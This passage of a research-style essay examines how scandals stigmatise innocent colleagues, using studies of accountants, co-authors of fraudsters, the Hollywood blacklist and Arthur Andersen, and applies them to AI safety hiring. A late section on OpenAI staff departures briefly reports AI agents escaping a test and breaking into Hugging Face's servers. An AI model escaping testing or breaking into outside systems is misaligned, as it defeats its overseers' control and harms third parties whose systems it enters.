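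Comparing accountants with human resources staff at the same company addresses much of the displacement problem, because a shortage of money should hurt both groups. In Shen's 2018 dissertation on the same question, accountants' turnover rose by 4.5% more than human resources staff's, and their chances of a later promotion fell by 8.2% relative to that group. If the scandal also harmed the human resources staff, these figures are too low.

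But some of the accountants had presumably made the mistakes themselves, so they weren't all innocent affiliates. The senior ones seem to have been forced out, since they took longer to find their next job than people who leave by choice usually do. Jiang and Shen found that departures rose only after more serious restatements, not after simple clerical errors. Employers apparently don't treat every correction as a disgrace, which is mildly reassuring for AI safety, where researchers often have to correct published results.

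In the dissertation, accountants who left between the start of the misreporting and its announcement had no worse promotion prospects than human resources staff who left at the same time. Leaving early didn't protect anyone in the Groysberg study, probably because those executives were changing jobs after their former employer had restated its accounts. The accountants found new jobs before the news broke, when employers had nothing to hold against them yet. Leaving early may therefore protect someone's next job change but not the one after it.

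People who join a company after a scandal may be tainted by it too. Scott Moritz, an anti-corruption specialist quoted by Radical Compliance, says he has friends who joined companies to help them recover from a scandal and then spent the rest of their careers explaining that they hadn't been part of the problem. A disgraced AI company would badly need experienced people to rebuild its safety testing, but the risk of similar suspicion would give them a reason to stay away.

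An evaluator is perhaps most like an internal auditor, whose job is to catch other people's errors. In the dissertation, turnover after severe restatements rose more among senior internal auditors than among other senior accountants. If an AI company released a dangerous model after its evaluators had passed it, people might ask why the evaluators missed the problem, even if managers had ignored their warnings. A policy analyst at the same company would be more like the human resources staff, somewhat exposed to the scandal but not responsible for the tests.

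### Separating stigma from displacement

Choi and Gipper compared staff at fraudulent firms with staff at healthy ones, which measures the combined pay loss from displacement and stigma, along with any punishment of the guilty. The executives in the Groysberg study had already left, so they should have lost no pay through displacement, and the comparison measures something close to the loss from stigma alone.

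The one-percentage-point difference between D + S (about 5.6% a year) and S (4.6%) does not measure displacement, because the 4.6% comes from well-paid executives at the moment they changed jobs and the 5.6% from entire workforces over nine years. For a warehouse worker at a fraudulent firm, S could easily be zero.

Choi and Gipper looked for signs of stigma in their data and found that pay fell even at fraudulent firms that avoided bankruptcy, though less than at firms that failed. So the losses don't depend on a collapse, but they could still come from layoffs rather than stigma. Pay was also lower in the years after the fraud for people who had left before it ended. Because these people didn't have to look for work during the scandal, Choi and Gipper suggest that stigma may have played a part.

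Layoffs weaken the evidence from early leavers. Fraudulent firms were shedding existing staff during the fraud, so some early leavers had probably been laid off, which can itself reduce pay for years. Choi and Gipper cite a study of Connecticut workers whose pay was still 12% lower six years after a mass layoff. The Groysberg study avoids this problem because the executives it covers had left before the misconduct began.

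Choi and Gipper cite research with the same Census records in which employees' pay fell by about 10% when their company went through an ordinary bankruptcy, and stayed below its earlier level for at least six years. Their own draft estimate of the loss after fraud was 9%. Losing a job can therefore reduce pay as much as a fraud does, even without stigma. Many fraudulent firms survived, so this doesn't rule out an effect of stigma, but a large pay loss after a scandal is poor evidence of such an effect.

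Comparing people from a disgraced organisation with people from one that closed for blameless reasons would isolate S only if honest failure did not harm reputations, and it may well harm them. Rider and Negro's *Organizational Failure and Intraprofessional Status Loss* examines how lawyers can lose standing within their profession when their firm fails. It studies Brobeck, a law firm that grew quickly in San Francisco during the dot-com boom and collapsed in 2003.

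Lawyers from Brobeck, which failed without a scandal, would be a natural comparison group for people from a professional firm that fell in one, such as Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. But if employers think less of lawyers just because their firm failed, subtracting the Brobeck lawyers' losses from those of Andersen's staff removes part of the stigma as well as the effect of losing a job. The difference measures only the extra harm from wrongdoing, which could be small even if people from both firms had a hard time.

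A law firm's partners own and run it, so other lawyers may have some reason to blame them for its failure. The same could apply to a senior researcher who helped lead a safety non-profit and approved its dependence on one donor. A policy analyst two years into a first job there had no say in where the money came from. If employers notice this difference, the analyst's career should recover more easily, but neither the pay studies nor the research on Brobeck can show whether AI safety employers notice it.

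## Penalties for colleagues of accused scientists and artists

Research on scientists who once worked with a fraudster is probably a better guide to careers in AI safety than the studies of pay after company frauds, because AI safety researchers build reputations much as academic scientists do. Employers know an executive mainly by job titles and company names, but they learn about an AI safety researcher partly from who wrote papers with them, who cites those papers, and what a former mentor says about them. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, point out that scientists often go on to work with their co-authors' other co-authors, because a shared colleague can vouch for skill and honesty that are hard to judge from outside.

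Film actors and screenwriters, like many fellows and grantees in AI safety, go from one short project to the next, and someone can reject them each time.

Neither science nor the arts is an exact comparison for AI safety. The best studies of innocent scientists cover biomedicine, where journals formally retract bad papers. AI safety researchers often publish online without a journal, and some companies' evaluation reports don't name the people who ran the tests.

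### Scientists who had worked with a fraudster

The US Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct investigations in research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other public health agencies. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens took 36 of the office's cases from 1993 to 2008 and listed everyone who had published with the guilty scientist in the five years before the finding. They removed anyone who had worked on a paper affected by the misconduct, which left 856 innocent collaborators. They also excluded all papers these collaborators had written with the guilty scientist, so the results concern only their other work.

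After the finding of fraud, the fraudsters' collaborators received 8–9% fewer citations per paper than a comparison group of 1,149 people who had published with an honest scientist on a similar NIH grant. The collaborators published as many papers as before. The average scientist in the study published about four papers a year, which eventually drew about 280 citations, so the penalty is about 24 citations for each year's work.

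Scientists who were little known before the case lost a far larger share of their citations than well-known ones. Citations fell by 34% for the least-cited quarter of collaborators, 20% for the next quarter and about 11% for the one above that, while the most-cited quarter had no clear loss. Hussinger and Pellens sorted people by citations, not age, and the average person in the study had been publishing for 17 years, so these results only suggest that junior scientists suffer most.

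A recent AI safety fellow whose only paper was with a disgraced mentor has much less other work to show a sceptical reader than a researcher with a dozen well-known papers. If the pattern carries over to AI safety, the senior people who are hardest to replace would be harmed least, and those who would have become senior later would be harmed most.

The penalty appeared mainly when the guilty scientist had relatively few citations, and collaborators of better-known fraudsters had no clear loss. By contrast, in Sawaoka and Monin's experiment, a senior fraudster cast more suspicion on a job applicant than a junior one did. Perhaps the collaborators of eminent scientists were better known themselves, or readers already had other reasons to trust them.

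Colleagues' citations began to fall a year before the official finding, which Hussinger and Pellens attribute to rumours. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, objected in its interview with them, *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?*, that such investigations are notoriously secretive. They answered that word can leak out, and that journal editors and other scientists sometimes voice doubts publicly beforehand. Their counting method probably contributes too, because they assigned each citation to the year the cited paper was published. A paper published shortly before the finding would normally collect most of its citations afterwards, so any it lost because of the finding would be recorded as a decline before it.

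When Hussinger and Pellens instead counted the citations received in each period, three of their four statistical models showed almost no penalty. The fourth, which compares each scientist with their own earlier record, showed a 9% drop. They have good reason to prefer that model because it removes lasting differences between people, but the disagreement among the models makes the result less certain than the headline figure suggests. They also describe their estimates as upper limits because NIH grant recipients are an elite group.

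The Office of Research Integrity names the guilty scientists and describes what they did, but their innocent collaborators still lost citations. A published inquiry may therefore not be enough to clear bystanders. However, a scientist who avoids a slightly doubtful paper gives up little, since there is usually another one to cite. In the hiring model, an employer likewise gives up little by rejecting a candidate who is easy to replace. An employer who rejects an experienced evaluator gives up much more, so the penalty in hiring could be smaller than the penalty in citations.

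Hussinger and Pellens worry that scientists who expect to share the blame will keep quiet about a colleague's fraud. An evaluator who discovers that a teammate has falsified test results would have the same reason to say nothing.

### Co-authors of retracted papers

*Costly Collaborations* (Mongeon and Larivière, 2014) followed people much closer to the wrongdoing, whose names were on the retracted papers. It covered biomedical papers retracted between 1996 and 2006 and excluded the authors responsible for fraud, or all of a fraudulent paper's authors if it was unclear who was responsible. This left 468 researchers who had co-written fraudulent papers and 576 who had written papers retracted for error. The study compared them with 1,862 researchers who had written other papers in the same journal issues.

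Over the next five years, 27.6% of co-authors on fraudulent papers published nothing, compared with 20.3% of co-authors on papers with errors and 12.1% of the comparison group. (The paper also gives a head count that would make the comparison group's figure 19%, but its other numbers imply 14% at most.) The typical co-author's output fell by 50% after fraud and 39% after an error, while the comparison group's fell by 18%.

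Output fell most for first authors, who in biomedicine usually lead the work and are often junior. After a fraud, the median first author's output fell by 65%, while first authors in the comparison group had no change. For last authors, who supervise the work, the median fall was 47%, compared with 17% in the comparison group.

Stigma can't explain all of this, because output also fell steeply after honest errors. A retraction takes a paper off everyone's CV and may end the project built on it, so a doctoral student could lose years of work whatever other people think. The gap of only 11 percentage points between fraud and error is a better clue to the effect of wrongdoing. Even that comparison is rough, because Mongeon and Larivière could rarely identify who had made an error, so the error group includes people who were at fault, and because a fraud may invalidate more of a laboratory's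 other work than a mistake does.

Scientific fraud can displace or discourage other researchers. Hussinger and Pellens describe the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, where two retractions for misconduct in 2014 led to a 40% budget cut. Half of its laboratories closed, merged or moved elsewhere. According to Mongeon and Larivière, a few young researchers gave up on research careers after the physicist Hendrik Schön turned out to have forged celebrated results that they had spent their time trying to build on.

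### Why citations, output and collaboration give different answers

Hussinger and Pellens found that earlier collaborators were cited less but that their output did not change. Mongeon and Larivière found that co-authors on retracted papers published much less, but they found only weak evidence that citations per paper fell. Those citations dropped by 17.6% after fraud, compared with 7.5% in the comparison group. The two results are compatible. The earlier collaborators still had their own projects and could keep working, though strangers trusted their results less. The co-authors had lost a project, and many had stopped publishing, which removed them from the citation comparison.

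Mongeon and Larivière found no difference in collaboration, which they measured by the number of authors, institutions and countries on each paper. These measures can miss a drop in how much scientists collaborate. A scientist who goes from four six-author papers a year to two still has six authors on each, and if a quarter of a group quits science while the rest carry on as before, the average team may not shrink.

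Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, studied 5,972 retracted papers and compared their 24,209 authors with co-authors who had never had a retraction. They concluded that stigma rarely affects collaboration. Authors with retractions had an average of 24.9 collaborators, compared with 19.8 for those without, and their number of collaborators kept growing over the decades.

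Sharma and Mukherjee's results are weak evidence that retractions do no harm. They compared scientists who had retractions with those scientists' innocent co-authors, so a penalty that fell on both groups would be hard to see. They also compared the groups by year of publication, not before and after each retraction, so a scientist with a retraction in 2015 counts as a retracted author in 1995 too.

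They also measured clustering, the share of a person's collaborators who have worked with one another. It averaged 0.54 for retracted authors and 0.91 for the others, which Sharma and Mukherjee take as a sign that retracted scientists' co-authors were forming fewer new ties. The gap may come from how they assembled the data. They seem to have started from the retracted authors' publications, so many of the other scientists would appear on only one paper, where all the co-authors have worked with one another.

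One possible explanation is that strangers judge a scientist by association, while close colleagues rely on what they have seen for themselves. None of these studies tested this directly. If it is right, an innocent alignment researcher could keep their collaborators after a scandal, but officials and journalists might no longer trust their work.

### Retracted authors who leave publishing

Memon and colleagues studied the retracted authors themselves, using papers from many fields that journals retracted between 1990 and 2015. Among authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 29% stopped in the year of the retraction and 16.9% in the year before, a total of 45.9%. The share among all retracted authors is lower, because these figures exclude those still publishing in 2020.

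These authors include both the people responsible for the retractions and co-authors who did nothing wrong. About 23% of the retractions were for misconduct, 33% for plagiarism and 24% for mistakes. Some of the authors would have left anyway. Many students publish one paper and then stop, so if a journal retracts that paper quickly, they appear to leave because of the retraction. Memon and colleagues therefore matched 2,743 retracted authors with similar scientists who had no retraction, and found that the retracted authors did leave earlier.

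The gap was wider when a retraction attracted more attention in the news and on social media, but 64% of the retracted papers drew no online attention. A scandal at a leading AI company would draw a lot, so averages over all retractions may understate the penalties its staff would face.

Authors within three years of their first publication were much more likely to leave publishing around the time of the retraction. Those who stayed kept and gained more collaborators than similar authors without a retraction, though the collaborators they kept tended to be less senior and less productive. Selection may explain some of this apparent resilience, since authors whose colleagues deserted them had probably already left.

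### The Hollywood blacklist

*McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) describes how accusations of communism spread through American film and television. In 1947 the US House Un-American Activities Committee questioned film workers about their politics. Ten who refused to answer went to prison for contempt of Congress, and their studios fired them. In 1950 a private company published *Red Channels*, a pamphlet naming 151 alleged communists and sympathisers in broadcasting. Between 1951 and 1954 the committee called hundreds more witnesses and pressed them to name others.

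Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao (American Sociological Review, 2010) used feature films from 1945 to 1960 to study what happened to artists who had worked with someone later placed on the Hollywood blacklist. They found that working together on a single film was enough to hurt an artist's prospects, although nobody could have known at the time that the colleague would be blacklisted.

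The average artist with such a tie was 13% less likely to find work, according to Stanford GSB's *Hollywood's "Red Scare" Spread Stigma by Association* (2010), a summary from Rao's business school. If 50 in 100 of these artists would otherwise have found a film job, 43 or 44 did. Actors who had worked with a writer whom the studios later blacklisted were 20% less likely to find work, probably because people held writers responsible for a film's message and the actors had delivered it.

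Fame did little to protect artists. The penalty was 16% for those who had appeared in a top-ten film, 10% for those in less successful films, and 9% for Oscar winners. But the most-cited scientists had no clear loss. Citations are evidence that other experts find someone's work useful, whereas a hit film mostly makes an actor easier to recognise. A studio worried about public reaction has more to fear from hiring a famous actor. A well-known AI policy advocate may be in a position more like a film star's than a highly cited scientist's.

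Tan and Wang found less evidence of harm to associates. They matched accused actors with past costars of similar age, sex and success, and counted film and television appearances. From 1950 to 1954 the accused appeared in about one title a year fewer than their costars, a large loss given an average of 1.45. If the costars had suffered too, those with repeated ties to accused actors should have lost more work, narrowing the gap, but the gap was no smaller for them.

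These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tan and Wang were checking whether harm to costars would distort their estimate for the accused, and a modest penalty wouldn't. Thirteen per cent of 1.45 titles is about 0.2 titles a year, which is small compared with a loss of one title and hard to detect. This conversion is rough because Pontikes and colleagues measured the chance of working, not the number of jobs. Tan and Wang's test also covers only ties between actors, so it omits the ties to writers that did the most harm. Some costars probably gained roles that the accused had lost, which would hide part of any penalty.

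### Why a political blacklist differs from fraud

The Hollywood accusations came from congressional witnesses, a pamphlet, a veterans' magazine and a Catholic monthly. Being a suspected communist carried no legal penalty. Signing a legal brief in support of the ten jailed witnesses could be used as evidence against someone. Tan and Wang found that people who had publicly opposed the congressional committee were 27 to 32 percentage points more likely to be accused later.

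Colleagues of scientists and artists accused on political grounds were in a worse position than colleagues of a fraudster. A scientist can condemn a colleague's fraud without losing anything, but anyone who defended a colleague against a political charge risked facing the same charge. Staying silent was safer, but it left the accusations unanswered.

People accused of communism could clear themselves by cooperating with the committee and naming others. Actors who did this lost less work, and the loss was no longer statistically significant after a year. Clearing a scientist of fraud doesn't require accusing someone else, but each of these clearances could add names to the list, and everyone who had worked with the people named then had a new tie to explain.

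Studios may also have misjudged their audience. Tan and Wang found no drop in weekly box-office revenue in large cities for films involving accused people. They looked at films released around the time of the accusations, before studios could recast them. Fear of a backlash seems to have done more to end careers than any boycott by filmgoers. In the hiring model, the studios overestimated the harm to their reputations, as Owsley's hiring managers did when they guessed at their clients' prejudice.

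Nearly all the lost work was in television, whose income came from advertisers who wanted to offend nobody. One grocer led a campaign that threatened to boycott companies sponsoring programmes with accused performers. A few determined people could therefore frighten a sponsor even if most viewers didn't care. An AI safety organisation that depends on one donor or one government department may be similarly exposed, and the present political hostility to effective altruism makes that risk more relevant.

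The penalty for accused actors stopped growing around 1954, when televised hearings damaged Senator Joseph McCarthy, the best-known anti-communist campaigner. It had disappeared by 1957, the year he died. Recovery from a political stigma may therefore depend on events outside the control of employees and employers. Accused women's losses lasted longer, well into the 1960s.

The penalty may have lasted even longer for associates. *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets* reports that as the blacklist weakened, the employment penalty for having worked with a blacklisted artist became larger than the penalty for having been on the list. The proposed explanation is that people notice and correct for their prejudice against the accused, but are unaware of their unease about the accused's colleagues. An experiment on physical disability, which is also becoming less stigmatized,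 produced the same pattern. If this applies to AI safety, a politician or employer who publicly drops an objection to a company could still pass over people who merely worked with it.

### Size of the effects

Memon and colleagues' figure covers people directly involved in a retraction, and Tan and Wang's figure for accused actors covers the accused themselves, so neither measures stigma by association.

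| Study | Group | Outcome | Size of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hussinger and Pellens | Innocent earlier collaborators of fraudsters | Citations per paper | 8–9% lower; 34% lower for the least-cited quarter |
| Mongeon and Larivière | Innocent co-authors of fraudulent papers | No publications for five years | 27.6%, against 12.1% in the comparison group |
| Sharma and Mukherjee | Retracted authors and their never-retracted co-authors | Number of collaborators | No sign of loss (24.9 against 19.8) |
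| Memon and colleagues | Retracted authors who left publishing | Left in the year of retraction or the year before | 45.9% |
| Pontikes, Negro and Rao, as summarised by Stanford GSB | Artists who had worked with someone later blacklisted | Chance of finding work | 13% lower; 20% lower for actors tied to writers |
| Tan and Wang | Accused actors | Film and television titles, 1950–54 | About one fewer a year |
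| Tan and Wang | Past costars of accused actors | Film and television titles | Little sign of loss |
| *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets* | Co-workers of blacklisted artists as the stigma faded | Film employment | Larger penalty than for the blacklisted |

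## Who leaves after a scandal, and what AI safety teams could lose

After a scandal, workers decide for themselves whether to stay, where to apply and which offers to accept. A safety team could lose its best evaluator this way, even if every employer in the field would gladly hire that person.

### Leaving a company that broke the rules

Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe used LinkedIn data to follow job changes at 735 large American firms between 2013 and 2020. They studied turnover after "stakeholder violations", meaning misconduct that harmed people other than shareholders and that regulators penalized. According to Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds*, penalties equal to 5% of a company's annual revenue were associated with a 3.93% rise in staff turnover.

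The 3.93% increase in departures is a small rise after a large penalty. If 150 of every 1,000 employees normally leave in a year, about 156 would leave instead. A company with sales of $10 billion would have to pay $500 million for the penalty to reach 5% of sales. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026) reports that the increase was more than 10% when the company had committed a new kind of violation or broken rules in more states, which would mean more than 165 departures per 1,000 employees. People left at every level of seniority.

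The employees who left tended to join companies in the same industry that had no recent violations. DesJardine and Briscoe conclude that most of them chose to go and that layoffs or worsening conditions don't explain the pattern. Briscoe also thinks people left because they were worried about their own reputations. His evidence is indirect. Ratings for culture and values on Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, dropped as departures rose.

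Those ratings fit a loss of faith in the employer at least as well as a fear of stigma. Someone who marks down a company's values has changed their own mind about it, and might leave even if nobody else would hold the job against them. Briscoe's earlier talk, *To Greener Pastures They Go?*, started from the idea that violations make employees see their employer differently and distance themselves from it. People who leave for either reason go to cleaner companies, so their destinations don't show why they left. An employer trying to keep its staff would need to know the reason, because a public statement clearing them might reassure someone who fears for their reputation but not someone who thinks the company behaved badly.

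*Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets* found nearly the opposite pattern. People whose managers had been caught in misconduct moved to organisations with similar histories. The results may differ because the people studied were at different distances from the wrongdoing. A fine for pollution barely affects most of a company's employees, so they can still pick a cleaner employer. Someone who reported directly to the culprit may have fewer offers, or expect fewer, and take what is available. If so, most safety staff at a fined AI company could move to a rival easily, but those who had worked for the person at fault might not.

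### Arthur Andersen's managers

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron and collapsed within months of its client. It had about 85,000 partners and staff, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. Sellers and Fogarty (2018), in *Long-Run Career Consequences for Andersen's Putative Partners*, traced 267 people who had been Andersen managers in seven Midwestern cities and compared them with people in similar positions at another large firm. The former Andersen managers were much less likely to keep working for a large firm, stay in public accounting or become partners anywhere in the profession.

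These managers had the kind of experience that AI safety organisations find hardest to hire. They could run an audit and train juniors, and some would have expected to make partner in a few years. Auditing also resembles AI evaluation, since auditors are paid to assess other people's claims independently.

Stigma is only one possible reason they left. Their firm had disappeared and the comparison firm had not, so they had to find new jobs while the others could wait for promotion. A manager who moves to a new firm also has to prove themselves again to partners who already have favourites. The study therefore measures the combined effect of displacement and stigma, as Choi and Gipper's study of fraudulent companies does, and the two effects can't be separated.

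Many years later, the managers' professional networks were as strong as those of the comparison group. This agrees with the evidence from science that close colleagues don't desert people after a scandal. But it also shows that loyal colleagues aren't enough to keep someone in a profession.

Some former Andersen people became partners at the four largest accounting firms, and they seem to be unusually careful auditors. *Fool Me Once, Shame on You; Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me* (Guo, Lisic and colleagues, 2022) compared 199 of them with 1,446 other partners at the same firms. BYU Marriott School of Business' *BYU Study* (2022) gives the main figures. Of the former Andersen partners' clients, 0.8% later had to correct their accounts, compared with 2.3% of the other partners' clients. Fewer of their clients reported suspiciously small profits (12% against 14.8%), which can mean a company has adjusted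 its figures to avoid showing a loss. Their clients also paid 4.4% more, which the researchers read as a sign of more time spent checking.

Tim Seidel, one of the researchers, thinks these partners are partly trying to redeem themselves. He says accountants still joke about shredding documents whenever Andersen comes up. His colleague Feng Guo thinks living through the collapse made the partners more sceptical of what clients tell them.

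Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison leaves out everyone who failed to make partner. As Going Concern's *Study* explains, the researchers also looked only at the four largest firms, because former Andersen people at smaller firms might not be comparable to their colleagues there. If the large firms were wary of anyone from Andersen and promoted only the best of them, those who made partner would do better audits than their peers even if the collapse had taught them nothing. That would also explain why so few of the managers traced by Sellers and Fogarty became partners. On this reading, the profession lost many people who were good enough to be partners but were passed over because they had worked at Andersen.

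The result may mean that the experience made people more careful, which would be a reason for AI safety employers to hire former staff of a disgraced evaluator. If the people whose careers survived were instead better to begin with, employers had been holding applicants tied to a scandal to too high a standard.

### New rules and new students

The United States responded to Enron and WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited. Under its cooling-off rule, a firm could also lose a client if one of its auditors took a senior financial job there within a year of working on the audit. *Independence at What Cost?* (Pandey, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules made accounting a worse career. It uses data on nearly 130,000 job changes at eight large accounting firms between 1997 and 2012.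 Andersen was not one of the eight, so the people affected had worked for its competitors.

Pandey and colleagues compared accountants with consultants at the same firm, in the same city and year. After the Act, the accountants' chance of moving into consulting fell by 5.4 percentage points relative to the consultants', about a fifth of the average rate. Their chance of joining one of their firm's audit clients fell by 3 points, more than 60% of the average. The chance of moving into consulting fell more for junior accountants (7.3 points) than for senior ones (2.6).

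The law directly caused part of this, but accounting firms and their clients went further than it required. Partners told the researchers that some clients stopped hiring from their audit firm altogether, in case a job later turned out to fall under the rule. Accountants also became less likely to join the clients of other accounting firms, where no cooling-off period applied. Pandey and colleagues think this is because auditors had lost the chance to learn about business more broadly. A 2026 summary of *Independence at What Cost?* describes a survey of about 80 audit partners, in which 62% remembered frequent collaboration between auditors and consultants before the Act and 23% reported it afterwards.

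The paper also reports that accountants' pay fell a further 4.4 percentage points behind consultants'. That figure is less reliable because the data company estimated salaries from job titles, employers and locations, and for these years it projected later salaries backwards.

Students appear to have noticed the change. Among first-year students planning to major in accounting, the share with high scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, fell by 4.7 percentage points relative to other business majors at the same university, or about a quarter of the average share. The fall was larger among students whose parents worked in business. These students presumably knew more about accounting careers.

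The Act came straight after the scandals, so students might instead have been avoiding a disgraced profession. But *Externalities of Financial Statement Fraud on the Incoming Accounting Labor Force* (Carnes, Christensen and Madsen, 2023) found that students were more likely to study accounting if a company near them had committed fraud during their formative years. These students also tended to be academically able and inclined towards public service, and more of them went on to qualify as accountants.

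This local comparison can't rule out a national stigma, because it would miss a loss of standing that affected every student equally. Still, it shows that a fraud can make a profession more attractive to people who want to prevent the next one. The same could happen in AI safety. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, public attention to AI risk surged, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some people who read about it may apply for fellowships. They will take years to become the senior staff the field is short of, and the accounting evidence suggests that the best of them will first look at what happened to their predecessors' careers.

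### OpenAI's safety staff since 2024

OpenAI is the best-documented case of safety researchers leaving an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained by August. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Those who left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders, and Collin Burns, an alignment researcher. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, had resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

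Several of them publicly described losing faith in OpenAI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leadership and had given up money worth at least 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing an agreement not to criticise the company. Someone whose main concern was how OpenAI looked on a CV would have had little reason to give up that much money for the right to criticise it. OpenAI did not accept the criticism and told Goldman that it was proud of its record on safety.

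People continued to leave OpenAI during later reorganisations. Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the company put its safety and research teams under one leader. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the company said it would involve safety staff earlier in decisions about models, while critics said the change would make it harder for those staff to delay a product. Gizmodo lists many of the same departures but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back on safety to release products faster. When a company dissolves a team, some people leave because their jobs no longer exist, which is closer to displacement than to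 stigma or lost faith.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders could more easily call this a scandal. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned in early October, citing the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his colleagues as smart and hardworking but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care. The company replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

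A few days later OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them over safety concerns. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Other employers have no public finding they can use to judge which account is right. The three researchers feared that the firings would discourage their former colleagues from speaking freely, which would hurt the company's safety work even if nobody else left.

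None of these people gave stigma as a reason for leaving. That is only weak evidence that it played no part, because few people would announce that they had resigned to protect their CV. People who publish their reasons are also probably those who left on principle. Others who left without explaining why might have done so because of pay, exhaustion or embarrassment.

Many of those who left stayed in AI safety. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, went there too. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, describes her move as part of a longer run of alignment researchers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. People also move between other kinds of safety employer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move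 from the field's largest funder to a job helping design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

People who make moves like these still work on AI safety, so the moves aren't diversion. If ten of the 14 people missing from Kokotajlo's count had found safety jobs elsewhere (the ten is invented), OpenAI would have lost nearly half its team, but the field would have lost four people. Even some of those four might have left for reasons other than stigma. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, went to Thinking Machines, a general AI start-up, but the public accounts don't connect her choice with stigma.

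AI safety still loses something when a researcher moves to another employer in the field. Projects stop, and the company that loses the researcher may be the one that most needs them. The move can also leave more of the field's senior people with the same employer, so a later scandal there would affect more of them at once.

### What the staff-flow data can show

Broader data confirm that Anthropic has been gaining staff from its rivals. According to Fortune (2025), the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

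More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Google DeepMind hired about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026.

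These ratios partly reflect how fast each company is growing. Zeki puts annual growth since 2022 at roughly 97% for OpenAI's research and engineering staff and 152% for Anthropic's. If those growth rates also held in 2025, departures that year equalled about 21% of OpenAI's staff at the start of the year and 7% of Anthropic's. Growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Anthropic's ratio was nearly four times OpenAI's, and OpenAI's departure rate was still about three times Anthropic's. (The calculation mixes an average over several years with a ratio from one, so it is only a rough guide.)

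If DeepMind had suffered a scandal in 2024, an observer might easily have mistaken ordinary turnover for its effect. The company hired about 12 people for every one who left in the spring of 2023, but only two for every departure by the summer of 2026. Current and former staff blamed rivals' pay, a shift from open-ended research towards products, and low morale. Zeki's researchers also pointed to tighter rules on publishing.

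None of these figures separates safety staff from other researchers, and neither SignalFire nor Zeki asked people why they moved, so the data can't show how much diversion there is.

### How small losses multiply

Even without a measurement of diversion, an invented example can show how the losses would combine. Suppose 100 people have enough experience for a certain kind of senior safety job. In a normal year, 40 of them apply, half the applicants get offers, and three-quarters of those accept, which gives 15 hires. Now suppose a scandal reduces each of these rates by a tenth.

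| Stage | Normal year | After the scandal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced candidates | 100 | 100 |
| Apply | 40 | 36 |
| Receive an offer | 20 | 16.2 |
| Accept | 15 | 10.9 |

Hires fall by 27%, although no single rate falls by more than 10%. If each of the three rates falls by a share *s*, hires fall by 1 − (1 − *s*)³. A 5% fall in each rate reduces hires by 14%, and a 20% fall reduces them by 49%.

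To get back to 15 hires at the new rates, the field would need 100 ÷ 0.729, or about 137 candidates, an increase of 37%. But the extra candidates may be less experienced. If the usual candidates have six years of experience and the additional ones have one, the 15 new hires would have about 70 years of experience in total instead of 90. The newcomers would also need training, and the field would have failed to hire some of the people best able to train them.

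A 10% fall is a guess, and the evidence supports it better at some stages than at others. It is plausible for job offers, since Hollywood artists who had worked with someone later blacklisted were 13% less likely to find work. Nobody has measured how many people a scandal deters from applying to AI safety jobs. A 10% fall in the share of staff who stay in their jobs looks too high. If a fifth of staff normally leave each year, the 3.93% rise in turnover that DesJardine and Briscoe found would cut the share who stay from 80% to about 79.2%, a fall of about 1%.

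The losses could also overlap, because some people who decide not to apply may be right that they would have been rejected. If employers would have rejected all four missing applicants anyway, there would still be 18 offers, with 12.2 hires instead of 10.9, and the total loss would be 19%. But the people who stop applying may be the strongest candidates, because they have the best alternatives, and a count of hires would not show that.

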